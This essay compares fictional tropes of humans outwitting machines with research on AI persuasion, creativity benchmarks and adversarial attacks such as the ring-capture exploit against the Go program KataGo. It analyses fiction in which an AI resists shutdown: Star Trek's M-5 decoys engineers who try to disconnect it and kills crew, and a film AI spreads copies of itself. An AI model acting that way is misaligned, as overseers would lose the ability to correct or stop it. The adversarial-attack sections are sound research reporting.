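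Some people go on to form attachments. Wenger and colleagues mention Replika, a chatbot designed for friendship and even romance. General-purpose chatbots can have the same effect without being designed for it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. GPT-4o had not tried to save itself, but in a story about a dangerous machine, the people who love it would be a serious obstacle to anyone trying to switch it off.

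Persuasion doesn't require attachment. Wenger and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The chatbot mostly argued from facts, and the effect was good. But people often feel strongly about such beliefs, and the chatbot was able to change their minds anyway.

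Some evidence supports Meg's side. The label effect and the preference for human replies both make people warier of a machine. But these defences work only when people know they are dealing with a machine, and they may weaken with use, since good experiences with AI reduce aversion to it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also warn that people who rely too much on an AI's sympathy may come to demand unconditional support, which could reinforce harmful behaviour. Most of this research covers a single session, so the effects of years of daily conversation are largely unknown.

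Emotion does give people strengths. Parents run into burning houses to save their children, and Craig's love for his son is a believable motive for resisting almost anything. But sympathy also wears people out. Health workers sometimes hold back empathy to avoid burnout, whereas a chatbot can reply as patiently to its thousandth user as to its first. On the present evidence, emotion exposes people to a persuasive machine at least as much as it protects them.

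### Would a machine with feelings break down?

Nobody can say yet whether feelings would harm a real machine, as they kill Rayna and drive the Cybermen mad, because nobody knows whether any machine has feelings or how to give it some. A model's writing doesn't settle the matter. In the summer of 2025, users posted conversations in which Google's Gemini failed to fix some code and then repeatedly called itself a disgrace. This looked like despair, but Google called it a looping bug, and a model trained on the writing of many despairing programmers could produce such text whether or not it felt anything.

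Human beings are the only test case for whether emotion destroys a mind, and most of them survive having emotions. The Cybermen are a special case even within fiction, since they have human brains and are horrified to wake up mutilated. Their horror is reasonable, but it is no evidence of how emotion would affect a machine that never had a body.

Rayna's story may even reverse the effect of emotion on decisions. In 1994 the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient whose brain damage had left his intelligence intact but dulled his emotions. When Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment, the man spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each, until Damasio told him to come on the second. Damasio concluded that feelings help people to stop deliberating and choose. One patient can't prove that, and other researchers have disputed the theory built on such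 cases. But if it is even partly right, stronger feelings about either Kirk or Flint might have helped Rayna choose between them.

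## "The Ultimate Computer" and the claim that machines cannot create

In "The Ultimate Computer", a *Star Trek* episode that aired on 8 March 1968, a machine collapses from something like feeling, but most of the episode is about Captain Kirk, who may lose his job to it. Dr Richard Daystrom, a celebrated computer designer, has built the M-5 to run a starship without a crew. To test it, Starfleet takes all but twenty people off the *Enterprise*. The original story, by the mathematician Laurence Wolfe, concentrated on Daystrom and his machine. According to Reactor, the scriptwriter D. C. Fontana added Kirk's fear of replacement as a comment on the jobs people were losing to machines in the late 1960s.

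M-5 does the work well. When it picks a party to explore a planet, it leaves out Kirk and the ship's doctor, McCoy, as non-essential, and chooses one geologist over another because of his experience outside Starfleet. Two starships then stage a surprise mock attack, and M-5 beats them. Spock reports that the ship reacted faster than it could have under human control. The commander of the other ships, Commodore Robert Wesley, sends his compliments to M-5 and to Kirk, whom he calls "Captain Dunsel", after cadets' slang for a part that serves no purpose.

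M-5 then destroys an unmanned ore freighter and kills a crewman who is helping to disconnect the computer. Spock and the chief engineer try to cut its link to the navigation controls, but M-5 has already moved the link and left the old circuits active as a decoy. When four starships arrive for a war game, M-5 attacks them with full-strength weapons and kills hundreds of people, including everyone on the *Excalibur*.

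### A machine with its maker's conscience

Daystrom modelled M-5 on the patterns of his own mind. He made his great discovery young, has struggled ever since to match it, and believes that colleagues laugh at him. M-5 is as quick as he is to see enemies, and it treats a war game as a threat to its survival. *Episode Review of Star Trek* (2008), in comments its author added in 2025, compares this to how today's language models absorb errors and biases from their training text.

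M-5 also shares Daystrom's belief that killing is wrong, which Kirk uses against it. M-5 tells him that it must survive because it will replace people in dangerous work, "so man may achieve". Kirk asks whether it must survive by murder. It answers that it cannot, because murder is contrary to the laws of man and God. Kirk has it scan the *Excalibur*, where nobody is left alive, and asks what the penalty for murder is. M-5 answers that the penalty is death and switches itself off.

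Kirk had used the same kind of argument on the space probe Nomad, whose rule was a badly drafted instruction. M-5's rule is one that most people accept, so it loses because it has a conscience and applies it more strictly than almost any person would, not because it lacks something human. It also applies it badly, since shutting itself down leaves the crew still aboard defenceless in front of warships that have permission to destroy the *Enterprise*. A machine that valued life would have surrendered to Wesley instead.

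The people Kirk has just saved are still about to attack his ship. His engineer can restore the shields but not much else, and Kirk orders him to leave them down. Wesley suspects a trap but calls off the attack. Kirk explains afterwards that any other commander would have fired, but he knew Wesley and "gambled on his humanity". McCoy remarks that compassion is the one thing no machine ever had. The remark is odd because, minutes earlier, a machine condemned itself to death for murder.

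Spock points out that lowered shields are the sort of trap M-5 should have set. Kirk's prediction therefore depended on years of knowing Wesley, a kind of knowledge that the experiments on emotional intelligence in language models left out. This human advantage is believable, but one success in a script doesn't show how often such gambles work.

Daystrom's plan rests on the belief that machines cannot create. He wants computers to take over dangerous exploration so that people can devote themselves to art and other creative work, which he considers their true calling. M-5 assumes the same division of labour when it says "so man may achieve". Neither the guilt nor the gamble involves creativity, and the most inventive move in the episode is M-5's decoy.

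### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The best-known statement of that belief is from 1843, when Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the long notes she added, she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to *originate* anything" and could do "whatever we *know how to order it* to perform". She suggested that it might compose elaborate music if somebody could express the rules of harmony in a form it could work with, but she held that the ideas would come from the people who gave the orders.

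Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in 1950, in the same paper as his reply to the argument from Gödel's theorem. He wrote that machines often took him by surprise, largely because he was hasty and careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from his mind and not from the machine. His better argument was that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every rule in a program without foreseeing what the program will do. Turing also asked who could be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

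Surprise is a weak test of creativity, since dice surprise people too. But Turing's argument about consequences separates two claims in Lovelace's remark. The first, that a machine only follows its instructions, is true of every computer, but it gives people no advantage if following them produces something new. The second is that people must know how to do something before they can get a machine to do it. If that were true, machines could outdo their makers only in speed and accuracy.

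The second claim was already false when M-5 appeared on television. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a draughts program that improved with experience until it played better than he did. He could not have ordered it to make the moves that beat him, because he didn't know them. The mathematical results of 2026 are much stronger evidence of the same kind. The remaining claim is that machines are less inventive than people, which researchers have tried to measure.

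### Ten words as different as possible

The Divergent Association Task, a popular measure of creativity invented by Jay Olson, asks for ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* gives "galaxy, velvet, hurricane" as the start of a creative answer and "cat, dog, hamster" as the start of an ordinary one.

A computer does the scoring. It represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the company the word keeps in a large collection of text, so that words with related uses have similar lists. For each pair of words it then calculates

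distance = 100 × (1 − similarity),

where the similarity is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for unrelated ones. The score is the average distance. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the similarities are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.7 for dog and hamster and 0.6 for cat and hamster. The distances are then 20, 30 and 40, and the score is 30. Three words with similarities of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 would score 85. The standard version scores the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs.

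*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared the creativity scores of 100,000 people with those of language models released between January 2023 and June 2025. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Gemini Pro roughly matched it. But the more creative half of the people had a higher average score than any model.

That result compares averages, so it is easy to misread. When set to choose less likely words more often, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of individual scores. That 72% consists of the entire bottom half and 22 percentage points of the top half, so GPT-4's average was higher than the scores of about 44% of the people in the more creative half, even though it was below that group's average.

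The newest of these models is about a year and a half behind the leading systems. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave the task to 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models tended to score higher, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Size alone may therefore not be enough for models to outscore the best people, although the study relied on estimates of the commercial models' sizes.

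The averages also don't show how repetitive the models were. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' main comparison, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope", and more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's contained "ocean". The most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4% of them. So although a single GPT-4 list looks more original than the average person's, a thousand of them contain far less variety than lists from a thousand people.

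The test itself also has a problem. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from WordNet, a database of English words, and scored them in a similar way. No family of models did better than the random draw. The task rewards novelty but ignores whether the words suit any purpose, and psychologists usually require both of a creative idea. This matters less with people, who can't easily pick words at random and whose scores correlate with their results on other creativity tests. A machine's high score could reflect either imagination or random word choice.

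Nakajima and colleagues therefore added a cue. For "unity", the words had to relate to unity but differ from one another, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Small models often did best on this version. More advanced models chose words that fitted the cue better but varied less, perhaps because companies train them to give suitable answers. So the original task is poor evidence either that GPT-4 is more creative than most people or that the most creative people are still ahead.

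### Imitating famous authors

Readers can judge whether writing is good as well as new. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Writers and models received the same brief: twenty extracts from the author's work, a description of the style, and an account of what the passage should contain.

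The writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work. They compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. A majority of the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the 150 pairs. In the 2026 paper, 131 readers without that training chose the AI passage in 56% of pairs, a margin that chance could explain. In the earlier paper, 516 such readers, all with college degrees, clearly preferred the AI's prose.

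The researchers then further trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The experts, who had earlier favored the human passages, now preferred the AI passage in 62% of pairs, and the other readers preferred it in 69%. Both groups judged the AI passage closer to the author's style about 80% of the time. The extra training seems to have removed the clichés and other mannerisms that had put the experts off. A commercial detector had flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages as machine-written, but it flagged only 3% of the new ones. Training a model on one author and generating a novel-length text typically cost $81.

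So in this experiment the human advantage held only with expert readers, and only against models that nobody had adapted to the task. Even that result may be out of date, because the models are from 2024. On the other hand, the task suited the machines, because it required only short imitations of someone else's style, with the events supplied. It therefore gives little evidence about who could invent a new style or hold a novel together. Lovelace could fairly have said that the voice originated with Han Kang, though the human writers were borrowing it too.

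"Better written" also meant different things to different readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) analysed the preferences of 101 readers across 1,471 stories and found two main types of reader. The first group, mostly ordinary readers, valued readable and richly worded text, while the second, mostly experts, cared more about how a story's themes developed and its mood changed. A model can therefore do well with the first group and badly with the second without either being mistaken.

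When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told the writers which passages an AI had written, several lost confidence in their own taste. Some decided that the value of writing lay in the process and intention behind it rather than in the quality of the result. That may be a good reason to read human authors, but a blind comparison cannot detect process or intention, so this kind of advantage could not help a human win one.

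### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Scientific research is closer to the inventiveness that might matter in a struggle with a machine. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. It used eight problems in AI research, such as selecting the data to train a language model on. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill did not count. Each attempt could use one processor for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, worked on the problems under the same rules, with at least two on each problem.

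Efficiency was measured by the computing time needed to reach a certain score, so a model that needed 20 hours when the best expert needed 40 was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the efficiency of the best human attempt on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The estimate is rough because there were so few problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, but the model was more efficient even at the bottom of that range.

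Jaffe and Sherburn include choosing an interesting problem in their definition of research taste, but they did not test that part. They gave the model ready-made problems, each with a numerical score it could use to see whether its last idea had worked. They also chose problems with quick feedback, and acknowledge that this may overstate AI's progress.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, removed that help. It gave models its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to automate his own tasks, and the AI failed them all. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the leading models averaged 65% of the marks. Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none of the six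 reached the employee standard on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These results can both be right. TasteVal's models received a score after every experiment, so they could drop a poor first idea after a few hours and try another. A research plan at Epoch gets no score, so the model writing it has to judge whether its first draft is ordinary and should be discarded. A model that overrates its own work is unlikely to discard it. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two tests also differ in other ways, including the models they used.

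Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, offers some support for the claim that machines cannot create. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, and ranked them before anyone knew the results. Another program then attempted them all. AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. The models had many good ideas but little ability to tell which were best. Their favourites were more often the most valuable experiment than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that their rankings did better than taking whichever experiment a model had written down first.

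People may not be very good at this either. Anthropic built a test of the same skill from pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers. It estimates that other researchers would agree with those answers only 77% of the time.

### Would it decide a contest?

The best-supported human advantage in late 2026 is therefore professional judgment, which is narrower than imagination. Skilled professionals are still better than models at deciding what is worth doing in their own field, and at recognising when a result isn't good enough if no score is available. Most people lack even that advantage outside their own work. GPT-4's lists of unrelated words were already more original than an average person's, though by a flawed measure, and ordinary readers like a machine's prose at least as well as a trained writer's. The professionals' advantage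 may not last long, given how much the scores at Epoch rose within a year.

Judgment about what is worth doing would matter less in a fight than in an office. Combat gives clear feedback, because a shot hits or misses and a ship survives or doesn't, and TasteVal's models did well with that kind of feedback. A machine also doesn't have to be original to win. M-5 beat two starships mainly by reacting faster than their crews. Better judgment would matter more in a long conflict, in which someone has to choose aims and allies and wait years to learn whether the choice was right.

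An inventive person can still win a round, as Lee Sedol did in one game of five against a Go program. Exploiting the models' repetitiveness might be more dependable. Someone who questions a copy of a machine beforehand and finds that it says "microscope" seven times out of ten can prepare for that answer. Kirk had the same advantage with Wesley, whose habits he had observed for years.

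## Go players and marines who outwitted machines

On 13 March 2016, Lee Sedol beat the Go program AlphaGo in the fourth game of a five-game match in Seoul. Lee, a 33-year-old South Korean professional, was one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo, developed by the company DeepMind, had won the first three games. Lee's win is perhaps the closest real event to a film in which a person beats a stronger machine through a flash of imagination.

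In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid of lines. Stones never move, but a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. There are about 10^172 possible positions, far too many for any computer to search. AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the search. One network, which had first learned from human games, picked out likely moves, and another estimated each side's chance of winning.

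### Move 37 and move 78

AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 of game two. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when strong players usually preferred the third or fourth, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance that a human would choose the move at about 1 in 10,000. The stone turned out to be well placed for fighting elsewhere on the board, and Lee lost the game.

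In game four Lee tried a riskier plan, taking territory along the edges and letting AlphaGo build a large area in the centre, which he had to break up to win. At move 78 he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. The network had given this move, too, a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search concentrated on likely moves, so it had probably examined this one very little. It replied badly, and still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate did not collapse until around move 87. AlphaGo then played some strange moves and resigned. Lee told reporters that he would not trade the win for anything in the world, according to Fortune's *Korean player beats AlphaGo* (2016). AlphaGo won the fifth game and took the match 4–1.

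Move 78 worked, but later analysis found replies that would have kept AlphaGo ahead, and when Lee retired in 2019 he put his win down to a bug in the program. Each side played a move that the same network rated as equally unlikely, so the match doesn't suggest that people have more imagination than machines. It does show that a program can be the stronger player and still misjudge a position badly enough to lose.

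Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, told reporters that the loss would help his team find AlphaGo's weaknesses. In May 2017 a newer version of AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won all three games.

### The ring of stones that KataGo misjudged

A later attack on a Go program won far more often than one game in five. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) asked whether a program far above human level could still have exploitable weaknesses. They trained a second program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

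A Go program normally learns by playing against itself. The attacker instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could give KataGo's network any position and get back the move it rated highest, but it could not see the network's internal numbers. The attacker started by playing at random against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones when it was winning often enough.

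The attacker first found an almost silly weakness in how KataGo ended games. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker reached positions in which KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost under the scoring rules in force. After its last move, KataGo's network predicted a win by 135 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. They then trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness.

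The new weakness concerned capture. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the enemy fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player therefore has to keep track of how many liberties each group has left. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
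2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
3. The attacker fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it. The ring is so large that its loss decides the game.

For most of a game like this, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. In one game that an expert analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 188 with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

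David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested an explanation. The network works out whether a group is safe by passing information from each point to its neighbours. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round to its starting point, and the network cannot detect that it has been there before, so it may count the same liberties again. If a ring has four liberties left and the count goes round three times, the total is twelve, and a group with twelve liberties would be in no danger.

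Wang and colleagues found good evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgment. They took positions that contained a ring and broke it by changing the colour of one or two stones. This made almost no difference to the real state of the game but greatly changed KataGo's assessment. Wu's claim about the repeated counting is less certain.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. Deeper search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer.

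The attacker was otherwise a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and when the researchers let the public play it online, it ranked at about a beginner's level after more than 2,300 games. Almost any amateur could beat the attacker, yet it beat KataGo, which would beat any professional.

This supports an important part of the trope. KataGo outplayed everybody and then missed something obvious, which would look contrived in a film. It was very strong in ordinary positions but played badly in a kind of position that hardly ever came up when it played against itself.

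### Who found the weakness

The best-known human victory over KataGo belongs to Kellin Pelrine, an American who was one level below the top amateur ranking, as the Financial Times reported in 2023. He won 14 of 15 games, without computer help during play, against a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest on a popular online server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

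Pelrine, the amateur who beat a top AI, was a member of the research team and learned the method by studying the attacking program's games, rather than spotting the weakness himself as headlines could suggest. That program had played more than a million games, according to Mezha.Media, which also quotes him as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had ever exploited the weakness.

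A program found the trick, but Pelrine and later players understood why it worked, so they could adapt it to new opponents. The attacking program won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, a Go program it had not trained against. Pelrine learned the general idea from the records and used it to beat both Leela Zero and KataGo, at settings that normally defeat top professionals. Other people have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

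### Attempts at a defence

Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022. He spent hours choosing positions with rings, and KataGo started fewer than one in a thousand of its training games from them. This stopped the original attacker, which won none of 400 games against an updated version that searched ahead. After the researchers trained the attacker further against the updated versions, it won 47% of games against a KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions per move, again by capturing rings.

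In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. In one, they spent nine rounds training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They then trained fresh attackers against each defended program. The table gives results for programs that examined about 65,000 positions before every move.

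| Defence | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Positions with rings added to training (version of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

All three attackers captured rings. To a human player the variations were slight and no harder to deal with than the original, but each defended program had learned to handle only the rings it had encountered. The third result is also evidence against the idea that KataGo's original type of network caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method instead, because a program that only plays itself may never face an opponent who builds such positions.

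One attacker found a weakness that did not involve a ring of stones. It set up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then needed to capture one back. The recapture was illegal because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position, and one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, though only when KataGo searched much less than it did for the results in the table.

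The defences made attacks take more computing, and attackers that beat a lightly searching program often failed against one that searched more. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs cut the original attack's success considerably but did not remove the weakness. Blocking a known attack takes much less computing than finding the next one before an opponent does. In the nine-round experiment, the search for attacks used 18 times as much computing as the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might do better if it kept updating while attackers were still learning how to beat it.

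KataGo has continued to train since these experiments, so its current versions may be harder to attack.

### A match with a head start

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, but he started every game with two extra stones. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, values them at about 17 points. He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns.

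Shin lost the first game heavily. In the second he chose an opening with a long, well-studied sequence of moves that fills much of the board, to leave KataGo less room to catch up. He won by four and a half points, though he thought he was losing for part of the middle game. The Hong Kong report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報, 2026) gives his estimated chance of winning at the start of the third game as 99%, and he won it by eleven and a half points.

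Shin's win was impressive, because many players would have expected KataGo to overcome a head start of that size. But the organisers had given him that lead, and he protected it mostly by avoiding complicated fights. In films, the heroes usually start far behind, and the machine has no 20-second limit.

### Somersaults and a cardboard box

The other favourite example comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book on AI and military power by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon analyst. DARPA, the American military's research agency, was developing a robotic system to detect approaching people. Its engineers spent six days improving the system with help from a group of marines. Then they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight marines to touch it without being detected.

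All eight succeeded. As Business Insider retells it, two of them somersaulted for 300 metres and two others hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way. Another carried fir branches and walked behind them, grinning.

According to Scharre, the system had learned to recognise people walking. A somersault changes a person's outline and movement, and a box hides the outline altogether. The marines needed no technical knowledge to exploit this. They could guess that the engineers had not shown the robot any somersaults, partly because the marines themselves had spent the week walking in front of it.

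The story is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Scharre heard it from a DARPA official, and the many articles about it repeat his book. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* names the programme, Squad X, and WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) cites the episode as an example of how brittle AI can be, but both are retelling Scharre. One version changes the 300 metres to 300 yards, and another changes the robot to a security camera. There are no published figures for how often the system detected people who walked normally, so readers can't judge how good it was, and the somersaults prove little if it often missed those people too.

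The marines' story is best taken as a believable anecdote about an experimental detector. It resembles the better-documented case of KataGo, which also failed in a situation its training had hardly covered. A current model that can describe pictures might well report that a cardboard box was crossing the road. Whether it raised the alarm would depend on what its operators had told it to look for.

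### What the winners had that film heroes lack

None of these machines learned during the contest. DeepMind had fixed AlphaGo's program before the match, so it played the fourth game with the same program as the first. KataGo could lose to the same trap 14 times without adapting, and the robot's training had ended before the marines' game began. Most AI systems of 2026 also have fixed networks while in use, but many can keep notes from one task to the next, and their makers can update them. KataGo's history suggests that updates matter a great deal, since training on a small number of examples made the original attack useless within months. An AI villain in a film can usually learn and has strong reasons to do so.

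The people also had practice with the machines, or someone had practised for them. Lee had lost three games to AlphaGo and had seen how it played. The marines had worked with the robot for six days. The attack on KataGo depended on playing against a copy of the program for as long as necessary, which few fictional heroes can do with the computers they face.

The challengers could practice because failing did them little harm. Lee was to receive $150,000 for taking part, plus $20,000 for each game he won. A marine whom the robot spotted could walk back and think of something else. The program that attacked KataGo lost many games while learning, but those losses used up only electricity and computer time.

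Some arithmetic shows how much the extra attempts are worth. Suppose that each new idea for defeating a machine has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others, and that the machine never changes. Someone with a single attempt will succeed 2% of the time. Someone with 100 attempts will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87,

or 87%. If the machine blocks each trick and similar ones after seeing it once, the attempts are no longer independent and the figure is lower. If the first failure kills everybody, it is back to 2%.

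Film endings usually take place under the worst of these conditions. Lemmy Caution has one riddle for Alpha 60, and Kirk has one conversation with M-5 while warships close in. "I, Mudd" is a little more realistic, because the crew practise on the Alices before they perform for Norman. But Norman co-ordinates the Alices, and the crew's dance to an imaginary flute has just disabled several of them. He could lock up the crew then, but he stays for the second performance.

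## "Independence Day" and the virus uploaded at the last minute

The attack on KataGo required a copy of the program and more than a million practice games. In *Independence Day* (1996), two men bring down a far stronger enemy within a day of having the idea.

Alien saucers 15 miles wide have burned major cities around the world, and their force fields can withstand a nuclear missile. David Levinson, a satellite engineer at a cable television company, thinks of infecting the enemy with a computer virus and writes it with researchers at Area 51, a secret base where the American government has kept a crashed alien fighter since 1947. He and a Marine pilot, Steven Hiller, fly the repaired fighter into the mothership and upload the virus, and the shields fail on every saucer. The virus doesn't destroy anything itself, so Levinson and Hiller still have to fire a nuclear missile into the mothership,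 and a crop-duster pilot has to crash into a saucer's main weapon before anyone learns how to bring one down.

The virus attacks an ordinary computer system with poor security, not an AI. Most human systems in 1996 were also poorly secured. In November 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread across the internet overnight and disrupted some 6,000 computers, by a common estimate a tenth of those connected. But Morris's program could infect only two kinds of machine, and he had been able to study the software that both ran.

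Levinson knows almost nothing about the aliens' software. Dean Devlin, who wrote the film with its director, Roland Emmerich, told fans years later that Levinson had found the alien code to be binary and had swapped its ones and zeros. That might garble a message, but it wouldn't produce a program that lowers shields.

### The same ending with an AI as the target

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) uses the virus against the Entity, a rogue AI that is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals. Luther Stickell, a hacker on Ethan Hunt's team, has written malware called the Poison Pill. To use it, Hunt must first dive to a sunken Russian submarine and recover a module that holds the Entity's original source code. The Entity wants to shelter from the coming war in a digital bunker in South Africa, and Hunt's team plans to trick it into entering a small drive there instead. Hunt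 plugs the Poison Pill into the module while parachuting from a biplane, and his colleague Grace traps the Entity just before it launches the missiles.

These heroes are better prepared than Levinson because they have a specialist who has studied the target, and they know where it is going. The source code is less useful than the film makes it seem, at least if the Entity resembles the AI systems of 2026. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and nearly everything the model can do depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. An old copy of the code would be little help in understanding an AI that had kept learning since the submarine sank.

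A bigger problem with the trap is that Grace should have captured only one of many copies of the Entity. A program "moves" to another computer by copying itself there and deleting the original. The Entity expects a nuclear war to destroy its other hardware, so it has a good reason to put a copy in the bunker, but no reason to delete the others beforehand.

### Six conditions and what they multiply to

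For a virus to disable a powerful enemy, six things have to go right:

1. **A way in.** The attackers' data must reach the target. Levinson has the alien fighter, which the mothership lets in although it has been missing for 49 years.
2. **Compatible code.** The target must be able to run what it receives.
3. **A known flaw.** The attackers must know of a mistake that will make the target run their code when it shouldn't.
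4. **Sufficient privileges.** Most systems limit what each program may do. A program that can dim the lights on the mothership may have no power over the shields.
5. **Reach to every copy.** Any machine that escapes can continue the fight or restore the others.
6. **Completion before the target responds.** The defenders must not notice and cut the connection in time.

Nobody knows the probabilities, so suppose for illustration that each condition has a 50% chance of holding and that they are independent. The chance that all six hold is then

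0.5^6 = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%.

Good-story bias works on an audience here because no studio films the other 63 attempts.

The result depends heavily on the guesses. If each condition were given a 90% chance, it would be 53%. It also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the plan. Splitting every condition into two, each at 50%, gives 1 in 4,096, though the attack has not changed. Yudkowsky has called this the multiple-stage fallacy. To avoid it, a forecaster has to estimate each condition assuming the earlier ones have held. For example, attackers who have already got their code running on the target probably know a lot about its flaws.

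Conditions often hold or fail together because they share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attackers own a working example of the enemy's equipment, like the fighter at Area 51. If they do, each condition has a 90% chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. The average for each condition is still 50%, but the chance that all six hold is

0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 ≈ 27%,

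about 17 times as high as before. Links between conditions can also work against the attackers. If the only way to find a flaw is to probe the live system, and probing alerts the defenders, then the third and sixth conditions can't both hold, and the chance of success is zero.

A central controller helps attackers even more. The mothership runs every saucer's shields, so the fifth condition is met automatically and the chance of success rises from 1 in 64 to 1 in 32, or 3.1%. If there were instead 30 independent saucers, and the virus had a 90% chance of getting through to each, the chance of reaching them all would be 0.9^30, or about 4.2%. That would lower the whole plan's chance of success to 0.13%. "Independence Day" needs the mothership for much the same reason that "I, Mudd" needs Norman.

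That last calculation is too pessimistic if the saucers all run the same software, because a virus that works on one will probably work on the others, even without a controller.

### Stuxnet and the CrowdStrike failure

The closest real counterpart to Levinson's attack is Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so the program had to arrive on portable equipment. It was designed to do damage only if it found one particular arrangement of industrial machinery. At Natanz it changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

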